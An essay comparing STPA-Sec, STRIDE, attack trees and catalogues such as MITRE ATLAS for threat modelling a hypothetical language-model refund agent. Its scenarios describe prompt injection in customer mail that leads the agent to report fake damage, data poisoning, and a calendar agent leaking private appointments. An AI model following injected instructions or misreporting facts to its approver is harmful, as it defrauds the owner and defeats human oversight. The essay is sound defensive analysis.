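# STPA-Sec compared with STRIDE, attack trees and attack catalogues on machine-learning systems

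## The four methods and the question between them

Threat modelling means reviewing a system's design to find how someone could attack it and what would stop them. Engineers use it on operating systems, ships and cloud services, and increasingly on systems with a learned component. This is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier in a car or a language model that answers a shop's mail. Engineers can choose from several methods. STPA-Sec, the security form of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), works from unacceptable losses down to the commands and circumstances that could cause them. STRIDE is a checklist of six threat types that analysts go through for each part of a data-flow diagram of the system. An attack tree breaks an attacker's goal down into steps. An attack catalogue is a maintained list of known attack techniques, such as MITRE ATLAS,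 a prominent one for AI.

A team with a deadline has time for one of these methods, perhaps two. In *THREATFOREST*, an Amazon Web Services paper on automating threat modelling, Leo, Dykyi and colleagues (2026) cite industry surveys in which organisations either skip the work or do it only for their most critical systems. To choose well, a team would need to know what each method finds and misses on the same system, and how many hours it takes. Few people have made that comparison directly for machine-learning systems.

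### Where the methods come from

STPA-Sec grew out of STPA, an accident-prevention method that engineers use on aircraft, nuclear plants and other systems where an accident can kill. They treat safety as a matter of keeping control over a system's behaviour, and a broken part is only one way to lose that control. Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, extended the method to security, arguing that safety and security professionals share the job of preventing losses. They focus the analysis on the system structure that allows a threat to cause a loss, rather than on the threat as the immediate cause. Security, operations and domain experts together list the possible losses and model who controls what. The analysis then produces a list of commands that could do harm, accounts of how each could come about, and design constraints that would prevent them. STPA-Sec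 differs from STPA mainly in counting deliberate acts among the causes.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines the method's terms. A loss is an outcome that the system's owners have declared unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of sensitive information. A hazard is a system state that, in bad enough conditions, leads to a loss. In the handbook's example, people may die if a nuclear power plant releases radioactive material while the wind is blowing towards a nearby city. Engineers cannot control the wind and may have no say over where the city is, so they treat the release as the hazard.

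A control structure is a diagram of who or what commands what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. It shows functional relationships rather than physical connections. Air traffic control appears above the flight crew because it instructs them, whatever the physical link, but the diagram doesn't imply that the crew will obey. Each controller, human or machine, acts on an internal model of what it controls, and that model can be wrong. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because the controller gives it, fails to give it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong length of time. Analysts use the same term in security work. A loss scenario describes how an unsafe control action, or a failure to carry out a command properly, could happen.

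STRIDE comes from Microsoft. Kohnfelder and Garg (1999), in *The threats to our products*, recommended it to the company's product teams for use during design. Their memo ran in an internal journal and, according to Shostack's *20 Years of STRIDE*, stayed out of public reach for more than a decade. The name is an acronym:

- **Spoofing** is passing for another user or machine.
- **Tampering** is changing data without authority.
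- **Repudiation** is doing something and being able to deny it.
- **Information disclosure** is a leak to someone with no right to the information.
- **Denial of service** makes a system unavailable.
- **Elevation of privilege** gives an attacker rights that the attacker should not have.

Kohnfelder and Garg defined a threat as any potential occurrence, "malicious or otherwise", that could have an undesirable effect on the system's resources, so even this checklist never dealt only with attackers. The analyst lists the threats to each part of the system, then looks for ways to mitigate them.

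The usual input to STRIDE is a data-flow diagram, which shows external parties, processes, data stores and the flows between them. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* recommends this diagram as the minimum. For security work, analysts add trust boundaries, lines across which one side should not simply trust the other. In the 2006 Microsoft article *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues call these boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram, because trust depends on the purpose. For example, people trust a dentist to treat their teeth but not to change their spark plugs.

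Attack trees reached a wide readership through Schneier's *Attack Trees* (1999), published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*. The idea is older, and Shostack + Associates' *Some Early Writing on Threat Modeling* credits a textbook that Ed Amoroso published in 1994. The input is a goal that an attacker might have, plus whatever the analyst knows about the likely attackers' skill, money, access and appetite for risk. The goal is the root of the tree, and the branches are ways to reach it, joined by OR where any one is enough and by AND where the attacker needs them all. In Schneier's example, the goal is to open a safe. A burglar can pick the lock, cut the safe open, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation beforehand. To overhear the combination, the burglar must both listen in and get the owner to say it. The analyst can use the finished tree to find the cheapest attack, or the cheapest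 that needs no special equipment. But the analyst has to think of the branches, and Schneier advises giving the tree to someone else for additions and repeating this as necessary, possibly over several months.

An attack catalogue lists attacks that other people have already identified, so analysts don't have to think of many of the attacks themselves. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains a catalogue called ATLAS. *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft* (Eidson) describes ATLAS as the new name for an earlier threat matrix and a joint effort with Microsoft and 16 other organisations. According to MITRE (2023), the entries are based on real-world attacks and realistic demonstrations by red teams, groups that attack a system to test it, and are arranged like those in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on conventional systems. In one case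 study, attackers deceived a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, at a cost of over $77 million.

A catalogue review starts from a description of the system good enough to judge whether a given technique could work on it, and produces a list of the techniques that could, with the catalogue's mitigations and case studies attached. ATLAS had 30 techniques at its first website release in June 2021 (MITRE, 2021), and 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques by August 2026, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a page by the security vendor Expel. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and added a filter that separates emerging threats from mature ones. Even so, the catalogue lags behind the attackers and researchers who supply its entries. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security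 guidance, keeps comparable lists for language-model applications.

### What a learned component changes

In conventional software, a reviewer can read the rule a programmer wrote for each behaviour, but training produces no such rule. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the root cause of a failure may lie in the data collection, the training process or the model's architecture, and that observing failures in operation will not fully reveal it. Most of the 31 papers they surveyed on STPA for learning-enabled systems modelled only the system in operation. According to the table in their survey, only two also covered development.

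Those papers were mainly about safety, but the omission also matters for security because an attacker may be able to reach the training data. Analysts can easily make the same omission with other methods. A data-flow diagram that starts at deployment has no store for the training data, so applying STRIDE to it will not prompt an analyst to consider tampering with that data.

Inputs also need a different kind of attention. A well-built order database stores a customer's complaint without acting on it, but a language model may act on it because the owner's instructions and the customer's words both reach the model as text. The danger grows when the model has tools. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes attackers who steer a model into downloading and running code or changing configurations, although none of the software has a code-level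 flaw. It also describes approval screens that display "Update customer record" when the underlying action is a direct change to a production database. Nguyen and colleagues obtained these threats by prompting a generative model with descriptions of agent architectures, and an expert then reviewed the results for plausibility. The list is therefore good evidence of what could happen, but it does not show how often these attacks occur.

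### A refund agent

A small hypothetical system can illustrate all four methods, but it provides no evidence for or against any of them.

An online shop lets a language model handle requests for refunds. The shop's system is an agent system, meaning software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. The tools here are a database query and a refund request. The external parties are the customer, a human approver and the bank. The system has two processes, the language-model agent and the refund service, an ordinary program that orders a payment only after the approver has agreed. Its stores are the order database and the log. Ten flows connect these parts.

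| No. | Flow | From | To |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer mail | Customer | Agent |
| 2 | Reply | Agent | Customer |
| 3 | Query | Agent | Order database |
| 4 | Record | Order database | Agent |
| 5 | Refund request | Agent | Refund service |
| 6 | Result | Refund service | Agent |
| 7 | Case summary | Agent | Approver |
| 8 | Approval | Approver | Refund service |
| 9 | Payment order | Refund service | Bank |
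| 10 | Log entry | Agent | Log |

The approver sees only the agent's case summary, not the customer's mail or the order record. No flow carries a completed refund into the order database. The refund service reports the result to the agent, which writes an entry to the log, but no one in the drawing reads the log.

The same arrow means different things under different methods. In a data-flow diagram, flow 8 is data that someone could forge or block, like any other flow. In a control structure it is a command, so the analyst has to ask when giving it would be wrong and what the approver would need to know to notice the mistake.

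### Component attacks and system-level scenarios

A component attack is one that an analyst can describe fully by what it does to one part or one connection. An example is changing the account number in a payment order on its way to the bank, which is classified as tampering in STRIDE.

A system-level scenario is a path to a loss that depends on how several parts, including people, interact, even if nobody breaks into any of them. Suppose a customer receives a refund and asks for it again a month later. The order record shows that the customer paid for the item and received it, but does not show the refund. Every part then works as its designers intended. The agent summarises the record correctly, the approver sees a reasonable case and agrees, the refund service has a valid approval, and the bank pays a second time.

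Can a method that goes through a system part by part find a path like this? Hernan and colleagues tell readers to break the system into components and mitigate the threats to each, but concede that they cannot prove the whole system is secure. They add that components that each resist spoofing may not resist it once they are connected, and that threats often appear only when systems are combined. An analysis of the system's structure, of the kind Young and Leveson propose, ought to find the threats that this approach misses.

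*A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS* (Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a conventional system, a model of a ship. (CORAS is another method of risk analysis.) An engine controller starts the pump of a ballast tank, using figures from the bridge controller. If the figures are wrong, the tank ends up with the wrong amount of water and the ship may lose its balance, even though each device does what it should. Sahay and colleagues regard finding such cases as a main advantage of STPA-Sec.

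STPA-Sec can find component attacks as well as system-level scenarios, and some of the other methods can look beyond single components. Sahay and colleagues picked STRIDE for their comparison partly because they think it also covers interactions between components. Schneier's attack tree for a safe includes bribing the owner, so an attack tree can include people. The STPA-Sec results for the ship include cases in which an attacker has compromised the engine controller. The methods direct an analyst's attention to different places, but only trials on the same system can show how much this changes the findings.

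Some findings can also be classed as either kind. Say that a customer's mail to the refund agent contains a sentence instructing it to report a damaged parcel with photographs attached. There are no photographs. The agent puts the claim into the case summary, the approver believes it, and the shop pays. One analyst may record this as malicious text that manipulates the agent, which is a component attack and can be described without mentioning anyone else. Another may record that the approver, whose job is to catch bad requests, has only the agent's own summary to go by. That is a system-level scenario, because the loss depends on what the approver can see. The first entry leads to a filter on incoming mail, and the second to a screen on which the approver can read the original mail and the order record.

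## How to run STPA-Sec on a system with a learned component

An STPA-Sec analysis starts with losses and ends with design constraints, and most of the work in between is the same as in a safety analysis. According to the *STPA Handbook*, analysts draw the control structure and look for unsafe control actions in the same way for safety, security and privacy. They consider the attacker late in the analysis, when they write the loss scenarios. That order explains much of what analysts find with the method and what they miss. The refund agent is a small enough example to show every step.

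### Losses and hazards

The shop's owners first decide which outcomes they will not accept. They can name the people with a stake in the system, write down what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss. For the refund agent they declare three:

- L1: The shop pays money that it does not owe.
- L2: Customer data reaches someone with no right to it.
- L3: A customer with a right to a refund does not get it.

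None of these mentions the language model, an attacker or a mistake by the approver. The *STPA Handbook* warns against naming components or causes in a loss, and has the same warning for hazards. "The agent is deceived" would be a poor hazard because it is only one possible cause. An analyst who began there might never ask how the shop could overpay while the agent was working well. A hazard should describe a state of the whole system and point to the losses it can lead to:

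- H1: The refund system has cleared a refund that the shop does not owe. [L1]
- H2: The refund system has put customer data where someone with no right to it can read it. [L2]
- H3: The refund system has refused a valid claim or left it waiting past the promised date. [L3]

H1 is a hazard even though somebody may still stop the payment in time.

Inverting a hazard gives a first constraint on the system. Inverting H1, for example, gives the constraint that the system must not clear a refund that the shop does not owe. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to advanced AI, uses this method to derive the constraint that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Constraints at this level set a standard without specifying how to meet it, because choosing a solution early can rule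 out a better one.

A further constraint applies when prevention has failed. If the system has cleared a refund that the shop does not owe, someone must notice and stop or recover the payment. The refund agent cannot meet this constraint because nobody reads the log.

### The control structure

Next the analyst draws a diagram of what each controller commands. For each controller, the analyst writes down its responsibility, then the information it needs to carry that out, then the feedback that would supply that information.

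| Controller | Responsibility | What it must know | What reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Request the refunds that the shop owes and answer customers | What the customer bought, what went wrong, whether the shop has already refunded it | Customer mail, order record, result from the refund service |
| Approver | Stop refunds that the shop does not owe | The same facts, and whether the agent has reported them correctly | Case summary |
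| Refund service | Pay each approved refund once | Whether the approver has agreed, whether the money has already gone out | Refund request, approval |

Some gaps are visible before the analysis itself begins. The approver relies on the summary, and no feedback comes back from the bank, so the refund service reports a result without knowing whether the bank has paid. The *STPA Handbook* describes the missing feedback as a common flaw, where a controller assumes its earlier commands took effect because it receives no feedback showing otherwise.

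Some arrows are hard to classify as control actions or feedback. This analysis treats the agent's reply to a customer as a control action, because the agent chooses it to move a claim forward and a wrong reply can disclose data or end a valid claim. An analyst could instead treat the reply as plain information, since the shop has no authority over its customers. Leveson and Thomas think that misclassifying an arrow usually matters little. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will pass over it when looking for unsafe control actions, but will examine in the next step what happens when that feedback is late or missing. The list of control actions below leaves out the agent's database query because the analyst has treated it as the way the agent gets its feedback. This choice affects what the analysis can reveal about stolen data.

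### Sixteen cells

Four control actions remain: the agent requests a refund, the agent replies, the approver approves and the refund service pays. The analyst tests each one against the four types of unsafe control action, which gives 16 cells.

| Control action | Not given | Given | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or lasting too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests refund | No request when the shop owes a refund [H3] | Request when the shop owes nothing, or for more than it owes [H1] | Request before the customer has returned the goods [H1] | Not applicable |
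| Agent replies | No reply when the customer must send proof to keep a valid claim open [H3] | Reply that contains another customer's data [H2] | Reply refusing a valid claim before the approver has decided [H3] | Not applicable |
| Approver approves | No approval when the shop owes the refund [H3] | Approval when the shop does not owe the refund [H1] | Approval after the promised date [H3] | Approval still open after the customer has withdrawn the claim [H1] |
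| Refund service pays | No payment order for an approved refund that the shop owes [H3] | Payment order for a refund that the shop has already paid [H1] | Payment order before the approver has agreed [H1] | Not applicable |

The last column applies only to commands with a duration, such as braking. A refund request, a reply and a payment order each happen at one moment. An approval has a duration if the refund service keeps it on file until a payment goes out. In that case, a customer could withdraw a claim and still receive the money. The drawing does not show whether the service keeps approvals on file, so the analyst has to ask the shop.

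One cell describes something the design rules out, because the refund service orders payment only after the approver has agreed. The cell stays in the table because STPA is a worst-case analysis. It includes unsafe control actions even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail or be inadequate.

A full entry includes the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard, as in "The approver gives approval when the shop does not owe the refund [H1]." The context has to describe the actual situation. A context such as "when the approver wrongly believes that the parcel was damaged" would include one cause in the entry and draw attention away from the others.

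Leveson and Thomas say that the four types are provably complete, meaning that a command can't be unsafe in any other way. A cell can hold several entries, and if a command includes an amount, the analyst also needs to check for too much and too little. But the four types cover only the commands in the drawing, so if the analyst has left out a controller, the table has no row for it.

### From one cell to a scenario

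For the cell in which the approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe, the analyst works backwards from the approval. A controller may give an unsafe command because it has broken down, follows a bad rule, has received an unsafe command from another controller, or has a false belief about the situation. For a human approver, the false belief is a good place to start.

The customer's mail about a damaged parcel and non-existent photographs, described earlier, would produce such a belief. Written out as a loss scenario, it reads:

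> Text in the customer's mail leads the agent to report damage and photographs that do not exist. The approver, who can see neither the mail nor the order record, believes the agent's summary and approves a refund the shop does not owe, and the refund service pays it.

The customer wrote to the address that every customer uses, the agent read the mail as it is supposed to, and the approver had the authority to agree, so nobody broke into anything. Much of the scenario could still happen without the hidden instruction, because a language model can also invent a photograph unprompted. STPA-Sec therefore keeps accidents and attacks in one analysis. At each point in the loop, the analyst also asks how an adversary could cause the same fault.

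Guidewords help to answer this question. *Improving Security and Safety Co-analysis of STPA* (Torkildson, Li and Johnsen, 2019) gives three examples: tampered feedback, injection of a manipulated control algorithm, and intentional congestion of the feedback path. The examples come from *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016), which applied STPA-Sec to the battery management system of a hybrid car and found shortcomings in the method.

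On the refund agent, tampered feedback includes the false case summary and an order record that someone has edited. An employee could manipulate the control algorithm by changing the owner's standing instructions, or someone could plant training examples that bias the model in favour of certain claims. An attacker could block the feedback path by sending thousands of claims, so that summaries reach the approver late or the approver has only seconds to read each one.

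In a conventional controller, the first two guidewords cover separate attacks. A false wheel-speed reading misleads a brake controller but does not rewrite its program. With a language model, one sentence in an email can both supply a false fact and change how the agent decides. Such an attack is worth recording under both guidewords because the remedies differ. Checking the claim against the order record addresses the false fact, while limiting what the agent may do after reading a stranger's text addresses the change in how it decides.

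A command can also go wrong after a controller issues it, or take effect when no controller issued it. For example, the approver may refuse a refund, but an attacker may send the refund service a forged approval. For these cases, the *STPA Handbook* has the analyst consider whether an adversary could inject, spoof, tamper with, intercept or learn of the command, which brings ordinary component attacks into the analysis.

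### From scenarios to constraints

Inverting the unsafe control action gives the constraint that the approver must not approve a refund the shop does not owe. This constraint is close to useless on its own because it gives the approver no way to comply. The scenario supplies the missing requirements. The approver must be able to see the customer's original mail, its attachments and the order record without any of them passing through the agent. The refund system must also record completed refunds where they will be taken into account in the next decision.

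Ordinary software can enforce some constraints. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, adapt the STPA steps to a calendar agent that reschedules meetings and notifies the people invited. In their example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its message to colleagues, with no attacker involved. They start from the user's interest in privacy and derive the requirement that notifications leave out private information unless the user has authorised sharing it. They then turn this into a data-flow rule that no call to the email tool may carry data that should be kept private from the recipient. They want a separate component to check every tool call before it runs, so that the rule holds whatever the model decides.

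They tested the idea in a formal model rather than on a working agent. Without the rules, an automated search quickly found private data leaking into an outside email. With the rules, the search found no violation in any sequence of steps up to a fixed length, and the agent could still reschedule events and notify people. The result depends on correct labels, because the checker can block private data only if it is labelled private.

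For the refund agent, a rule outside the model could stop a second refund on the same order or cap the amount, but it could not establish whether a parcel arrived damaged. The approver still has to judge that. Doshi and colleagues point out that people who face too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop paying attention. A constraint that gives the approver more to read therefore needs a second one limiting the number of cases per hour, or the approver will not take in the added information.

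### Choices that decide the result

Two competent teams could follow these steps on the same refund agent and produce different lists. Much of the difference would come from decisions they made before they started filling in the table.

The declared losses determine what counts as a problem. Because L3 is on the list, a filter's refusal of an unusual claim can itself be an unsafe control action. Without L3, a filter that refused every unusual claim would look like an excellent safeguard. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, show how much the choice of stakeholders can enlarge an analysis. They applied a modified STPA, not STPA-Sec, to an assistant that recommends hiking trails, and had a language model propose much of the content. Twenty stakeholders, including local businesses and trail managers, led to 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, which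 they merged into 50.

They say they would not otherwise have expected some of those hazards, such as sending hikers into ecologically sensitive areas. Others look more like missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard. The *STPA Handbook* generally advises keeping to about seven to ten system-level hazards, because reviewers struggle to spot what is missing from a long list. Searching widely for stakeholders and then choosing losses strictly would help the team find unexpected hazards and keep the list short, provided that it writes down what it has excluded.

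The boundary of the control structure matters as much. A diagram of the refund agent in operation leaves out the people who choose the model or write its instructions. Hong and colleagues include such people as controllers. One of their control actions is a data scientist changing the model version or the prompt, which is unsafe if, for example, the data scientist upgrades the model without properly analyzing how the new one works with the rest of the system. Adding a row for this action to the refund agent's table would raise the question of who checks that a new model still treats instructions in customer mail as mere text, which none of the 16 cells covers.

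DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA by Qi and colleagues, takes the analysis back to earlier stages by adding control loops for data preparation and training. It also models the layers inside a neural network. Qi and colleagues applied it to an automatic emergency braking system and compared the result with an earlier STPA analysis of such a system. They mainly compared the control structures, reasoning that more control actions can lead to more unsafe control actions and more scenarios. That is almost true by construction, so a longer list is little evidence that the extra entries matter. The added loops are useful for security, though, because they let analysts include poisoned training data in the control structure.

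The analyst's own tools can belong there too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The controllers include the model, the software that validates its output and an engineer on call. The resulting hazards include a model call that nobody logs and a tampered system description that steers the analysis. A shop that pasted its customers' mail into such a tool as sample data would expose its threat analysis to the same attack as its refund agent.

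Every extension adds work. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. At the same rate, the refund agent's 16 cells could lead to 64 scenarios. Adding two control actions for developers, one for changing the model and one for changing the instructions, would raise that to 96.

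The analyst also has to identify what the controller believes, which is harder with a learned component. In the handbook's braking example, the controller has a definite belief, such as "the aircraft has landed", that the analyst can trace to a sensor. A language model has no labelled entry for a belief such as "the shop has not yet refunded this order". Parada (2023), in *A Systems Theory Approach to Cybersecuring a Supervised Machine Learning System*, gives the opacity of models with millions or billions of parameters as a reason to study the system as a whole. *RL-STPA* (2026), which covers controllers trained by reinforcement learning, concludes that analysts must reinterpret the STPA steps for a trained policy.

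A workable substitute is to list the facts that must be true for the command to be right, then identify where the model could get each one. Before requesting a refund, the refund agent must correctly determine that the sender is the customer, that the goods were faulty, that no refund has been issued, and that the mail is a claim to assess rather than an order to obey. The order record only partly supports the first two and does not show earlier refunds. For the last, the agent depends on its training and the owner's instructions, and no feedback corrects its mistakes. An analyst who writes only "the model misunderstands the request" will miss these differences.

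The approver also has beliefs about the agent. If the agent's summaries have been accurate for six months, the approver may reasonably stop doubting them, and a change of model could suddenly make that trust misplaced. The analysis has no obvious place for this scenario unless the diagram includes the developers and a notice from them to the approver about the change.

### Where the analysis goes wrong

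Many weak scenarios don't explain how the attack happens. "The approver approves a refund that the shop does not owe because an attacker has compromised the agent" has the right form, but it tells a designer almost nothing useful, because "compromised" could mean a sentence in an email, a stolen administrator password or poisoned training data. The *STPA Handbook* includes a version of one of its own examples, marked as unfinished, that says a controller does not receive a signal but does not yet explain why. It also warns against listing single factors such as "sensor failure", because a list hides how several factors combine.

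STPA-Sec leads the analyst to ask how an adversary could tamper with the feedback, but completing the scenario takes someone who knows attacks. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu et al., 2021) lists this lack of guidance on deliberate causes as one of the method's two main limitations. The gap is probably wider for learned components, because an experienced network engineer may know many ways to forge a message but no way to poison a training set.

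Writing scenarios in a more structured way can help in part. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, to help newcomers who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. The thesis *Application of STPA-Sec for analyzing cybersecurity of autonomous mining systems* instead makes the unsafe control action the goal of an attack tree. For the refund agent, a simple test is whether the scenario identifies the text or data that the attacker changes, the flow it arrives by, the belief it alters and the person or program that should have caught the change.

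Data theft is a harder problem, because it can be missing from the analysis. The shop has declared disclosure a loss, and one cell deals with a reply that contains another customer's data. The analysis catches that disclosure because the reply is a command. But someone could copy the case summaries on their way to the approver, or read the log, while the agent requests the right refunds, the approver approves them, the refund service pays them and the customers get correct replies. None of the 16 cells covers this theft, because every command is correct.

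The adversary questions include disclosure, but they do not fix this problem, because the analyst reaches them while looking for causes of an unsafe control action or of a command that goes wrong. Copying a message causes neither, since the message still arrives intact. Yu et al. give the example of updating a vehicle's software, where the control actions are a request and a response. An analyst will ask what happens if the vehicle accepts an illegal request or drops a valid response, but nothing directly prompts them to ask whether someone is eavesdropping.

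Torkildson and colleagues had the same difficulty with an autonomous boat, even though their list of unacceptable losses included loss of information. Encrypting the boat's communications could seem relevant only to logging, which did not steer the boat. The refund agent's log is just as easy to leave out of the control structure, because it issues no commands and gives no feedback to anyone.

An analyst can bring the log back into the analysis by adding a controller, an administrator whose commands grant and withdraw access to it. "The administrator leaves access open after an employee has left" is then an unsafe control action that leads to H2. But the analyst will add that row only after noticing that the log needs protection, which the analysis was supposed to reveal. Yu et al. instead change the method itself and build the analysis on a structure of data flows.

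Proponents of STPA-Sec answer the complaint about unfinished scenarios by arguing that how the case summary became false hardly matters if the analysis concentrates on structure rather than threats, as Young and Leveson propose. A hidden instruction, a corrupt employee and an accidental error by the model all lead to the same payment, because the summary is the approver's only source of information. Giving the approver the original mail helps against all three, including variants nobody has thought of.

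*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) takes this approach to an AI data centre that has to withstand a hostile state. It starts from goals and losses rather than threats, and removes steps and features that the centre does not need. The design choices include fixed software, no networking, restricted physical inputs and as few people on site as possible. Designers can justify removing the network without cataloguing remote attacks. The slides report these choices and favourable comments from an executive, but no attempt by attackers to defeat the design.

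The argument is persuasive when one design change blocks many attack routes, as it does for the approver. It is weaker when the route determines whether the change works. An attacker who can edit the order database, for example, can make the record confirm the false claim, so the approver's check won't catch it. The argument doesn't apply to the copied summaries, because the analysis did not identify a design flaw that could matter more than the route.

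## How to run STRIDE on the same system

An analyst using STRIDE starts by drawing a data-flow diagram of the system rather than by listing its losses. The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, considers the threat types that apply to each part, writes down the threats and ranks them. The analyst therefore considers attackers as soon as the diagram is finished, much earlier than in STPA-Sec.

### Drawing the system

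The refund agent's diagram has three external parties, two processes, two data stores and ten data flows. Hernan and colleagues give rules of thumb for checking such a diagram, including that every data store needs a writer and a reader. In their example, the first drawing shows sales figures going into a database that nothing reads. They add a reader, even though a designer might consider it out of scope. The refund agent's diagram fails the same check twice, because nothing in it reads the log or writes to the order database.

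Asking the shop who writes to the order database could be the most useful step in the review, because it would expose the missing record of completed refunds. The six threat types are unlikely to lead an analyst to this gap, because they apply only to what the diagram shows, and it omits this flow. The count below uses the diagram unchanged so that both methods are applied to the same system.

The analyst also has to decide how to draw the model in the diagram. Jaal and Bahsi (2025), in *Holistic Cyber Threat Modeling for Machine Learning-Based Systems*, applied STRIDE to a remote patient-monitoring system. They criticise earlier studies for drawing the model as an external party, which leaves out model tampering and theft. They drew the registry of trained models as a data store because it answers queries but does not start connections. They drew data preparation, training, tuning and performance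 monitoring as processes. The refund agent chooses its own actions, so a process suits it better than a data store.

A shop that rents its model might instead draw the model as an external party. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha, 2026) does this for a robot that gets its plans from a language model in the cloud, because the robot's owner controls neither the model's weights nor the provider's computers. The paper still examines the data going to and from the model. For the refund agent, this approach would mean separating the shop's own program from the provider's model and adding two data flows between them.

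Trust boundaries matter even more, because many analysts skip whatever lies inside one. Jaal and Bahsi do this, and *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), another healthcare study, treats flows within each of its eight boundaries as secure. If the analyst draws a single boundary around all the shop's software, only five flows cross it: the customer's mail, the reply, the case summary, the approval and the payment order. The agent's refund request stays inside, so the analyst skips it, even though a manipulated agent would send exactly that. If the analyst gives the agent its own boundary because it reads strangers' text, all ten flows cross a boundary.

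Hernan and colleagues would spend less effort on data flows inside a trust boundary but still examine them, since the boundary may be in the wrong place or the design may change.

### Fifty-five prompts

Microsoft used to have its developers brainstorm threats from a diagram. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) reports that this worked much better with some structure. In the version called STRIDE-per-element, the analyst checks each part of the diagram against a chart of the threat types that apply to that kind of part. The usual chart lists three threat types for a data store, but *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) adds repudiation when the data store is a log, which an attacker may want to delete.

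| Part of the refund agent | Threat types that apply | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Customer, approver, bank | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 × 2 = 6 |
| Agent, refund service | All six | 2 × 6 = 12 |
| Order database | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 3 |
| Log | The same three, and repudiation | 4 |
| Ten flows | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 10 × 3 = 30 |
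| **Total** | | **55** |

STRIDE charts differ slightly. The one Nagaraja and colleagues use lists four threat types for every data store, which would add one prompt for the order database.

A prompt is a reason to consider a threat, which may turn out not to matter. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a tiny diagram produces at least 18 threats, many of them not meaningful. For example, if any program may call a component, it doesn't matter that one caller can pose as another. The main work is judging each case. One prompt can also lead to several threats, as with an order database, which can be tampered with in many ways.

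The chart reflects the flaws Microsoft was fixing at the time. Shostack traces it to an unpublished analysis of reported vulnerabilities and does not claim that it suits everyone. An unmarked cell means that Microsoft seldom saw that problem in its own products, which is weak evidence about a language model with access to a refund tool.

The alternative is STRIDE-per-interaction, in which the analyst considers the sender, the receiver and what passes between them together. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022) gives the example of a sensor that sends data to a gateway, which can deny having received the data if it keeps no log. On the refund agent, the analyst would treat the approver, the approval and the refund service as one unit and ask whether someone other than the approver could send the approval, whether the approver could deny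 sending it, and whether the service could deny receiving it.

An analyst going element by element would meet these questions in three places and might record the same forged approval twice. Hernan and colleagues welcome a little such redundancy. Jaal and Bahsi recommend going element by element for small and medium systems. For large ones they recommend going by interaction, which means examining only the flows that cross a boundary. The refund agent is small enough to go through element by element.

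### From prompts to ranked threats

A threat needs enough detail for someone else to check it. The template that Mbaka and Tuma gave their participants has fields for the part, the threat type, a description and any assumption. The description should explain the steps of the attack and its effect. The assumption is something about the system that the analyst has taken to be true and that may turn out to be false. Six of the refund agent's threats, one of each type, could look like this:

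| Part | Type | Threat | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Spoofing | An attacker sends the refund service an approval in the approver's name, and the service pays | The service does not verify who sent an approval |
| Payment order | Tampering | An attacker on the network raises the amount before the order reaches the bank | The order has no signature |
| Approver | Repudiation | The approver agrees to a friend's false claim and later denies it | The service does not record who approved |
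| Order database | Information disclosure | An employee copies customers' names, addresses and orders | Any staff account can read the database |
| Agent | Denial of service | Thousands of long mails keep the agent from reaching real claims | The shop sets no limit per sender |
| Refund service | Elevation of privilege | An employee without payment rights changes a setting so that the service pays without approval | Any staff account can change the settings |

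Two of these threats show what STRIDE adds to the earlier analysis. The STPA-Sec table missed thefts such as copying the order database, but an analyst using STRIDE finds this one as soon as the review reaches the database. The forged approval also comes up early, under spoofing, whereas a team using STPA-Sec could run out of time before reaching it.

The threat type alone doesn't tell the analyst how an attack works. *Threat Trees* (Shostack, 2014) provides ready-made trees that show this for the combinations of part and threat type. Such a tree helped Hernan and colleagues find an attack they had not thought of on their sales system. One question in the tree for tampering with a flow is whether the flow has a defence against replay, in which someone resends a valid message. In their system, a salesperson could submit the same figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii.

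An attacker who captures one of the refund agent's approvals could send it again and get a second payment. Giving each approval a unique number that the refund service accepts only once would prevent this. A customer could still claim the same refund again a month later, because the approver would issue a new approval with a new number.

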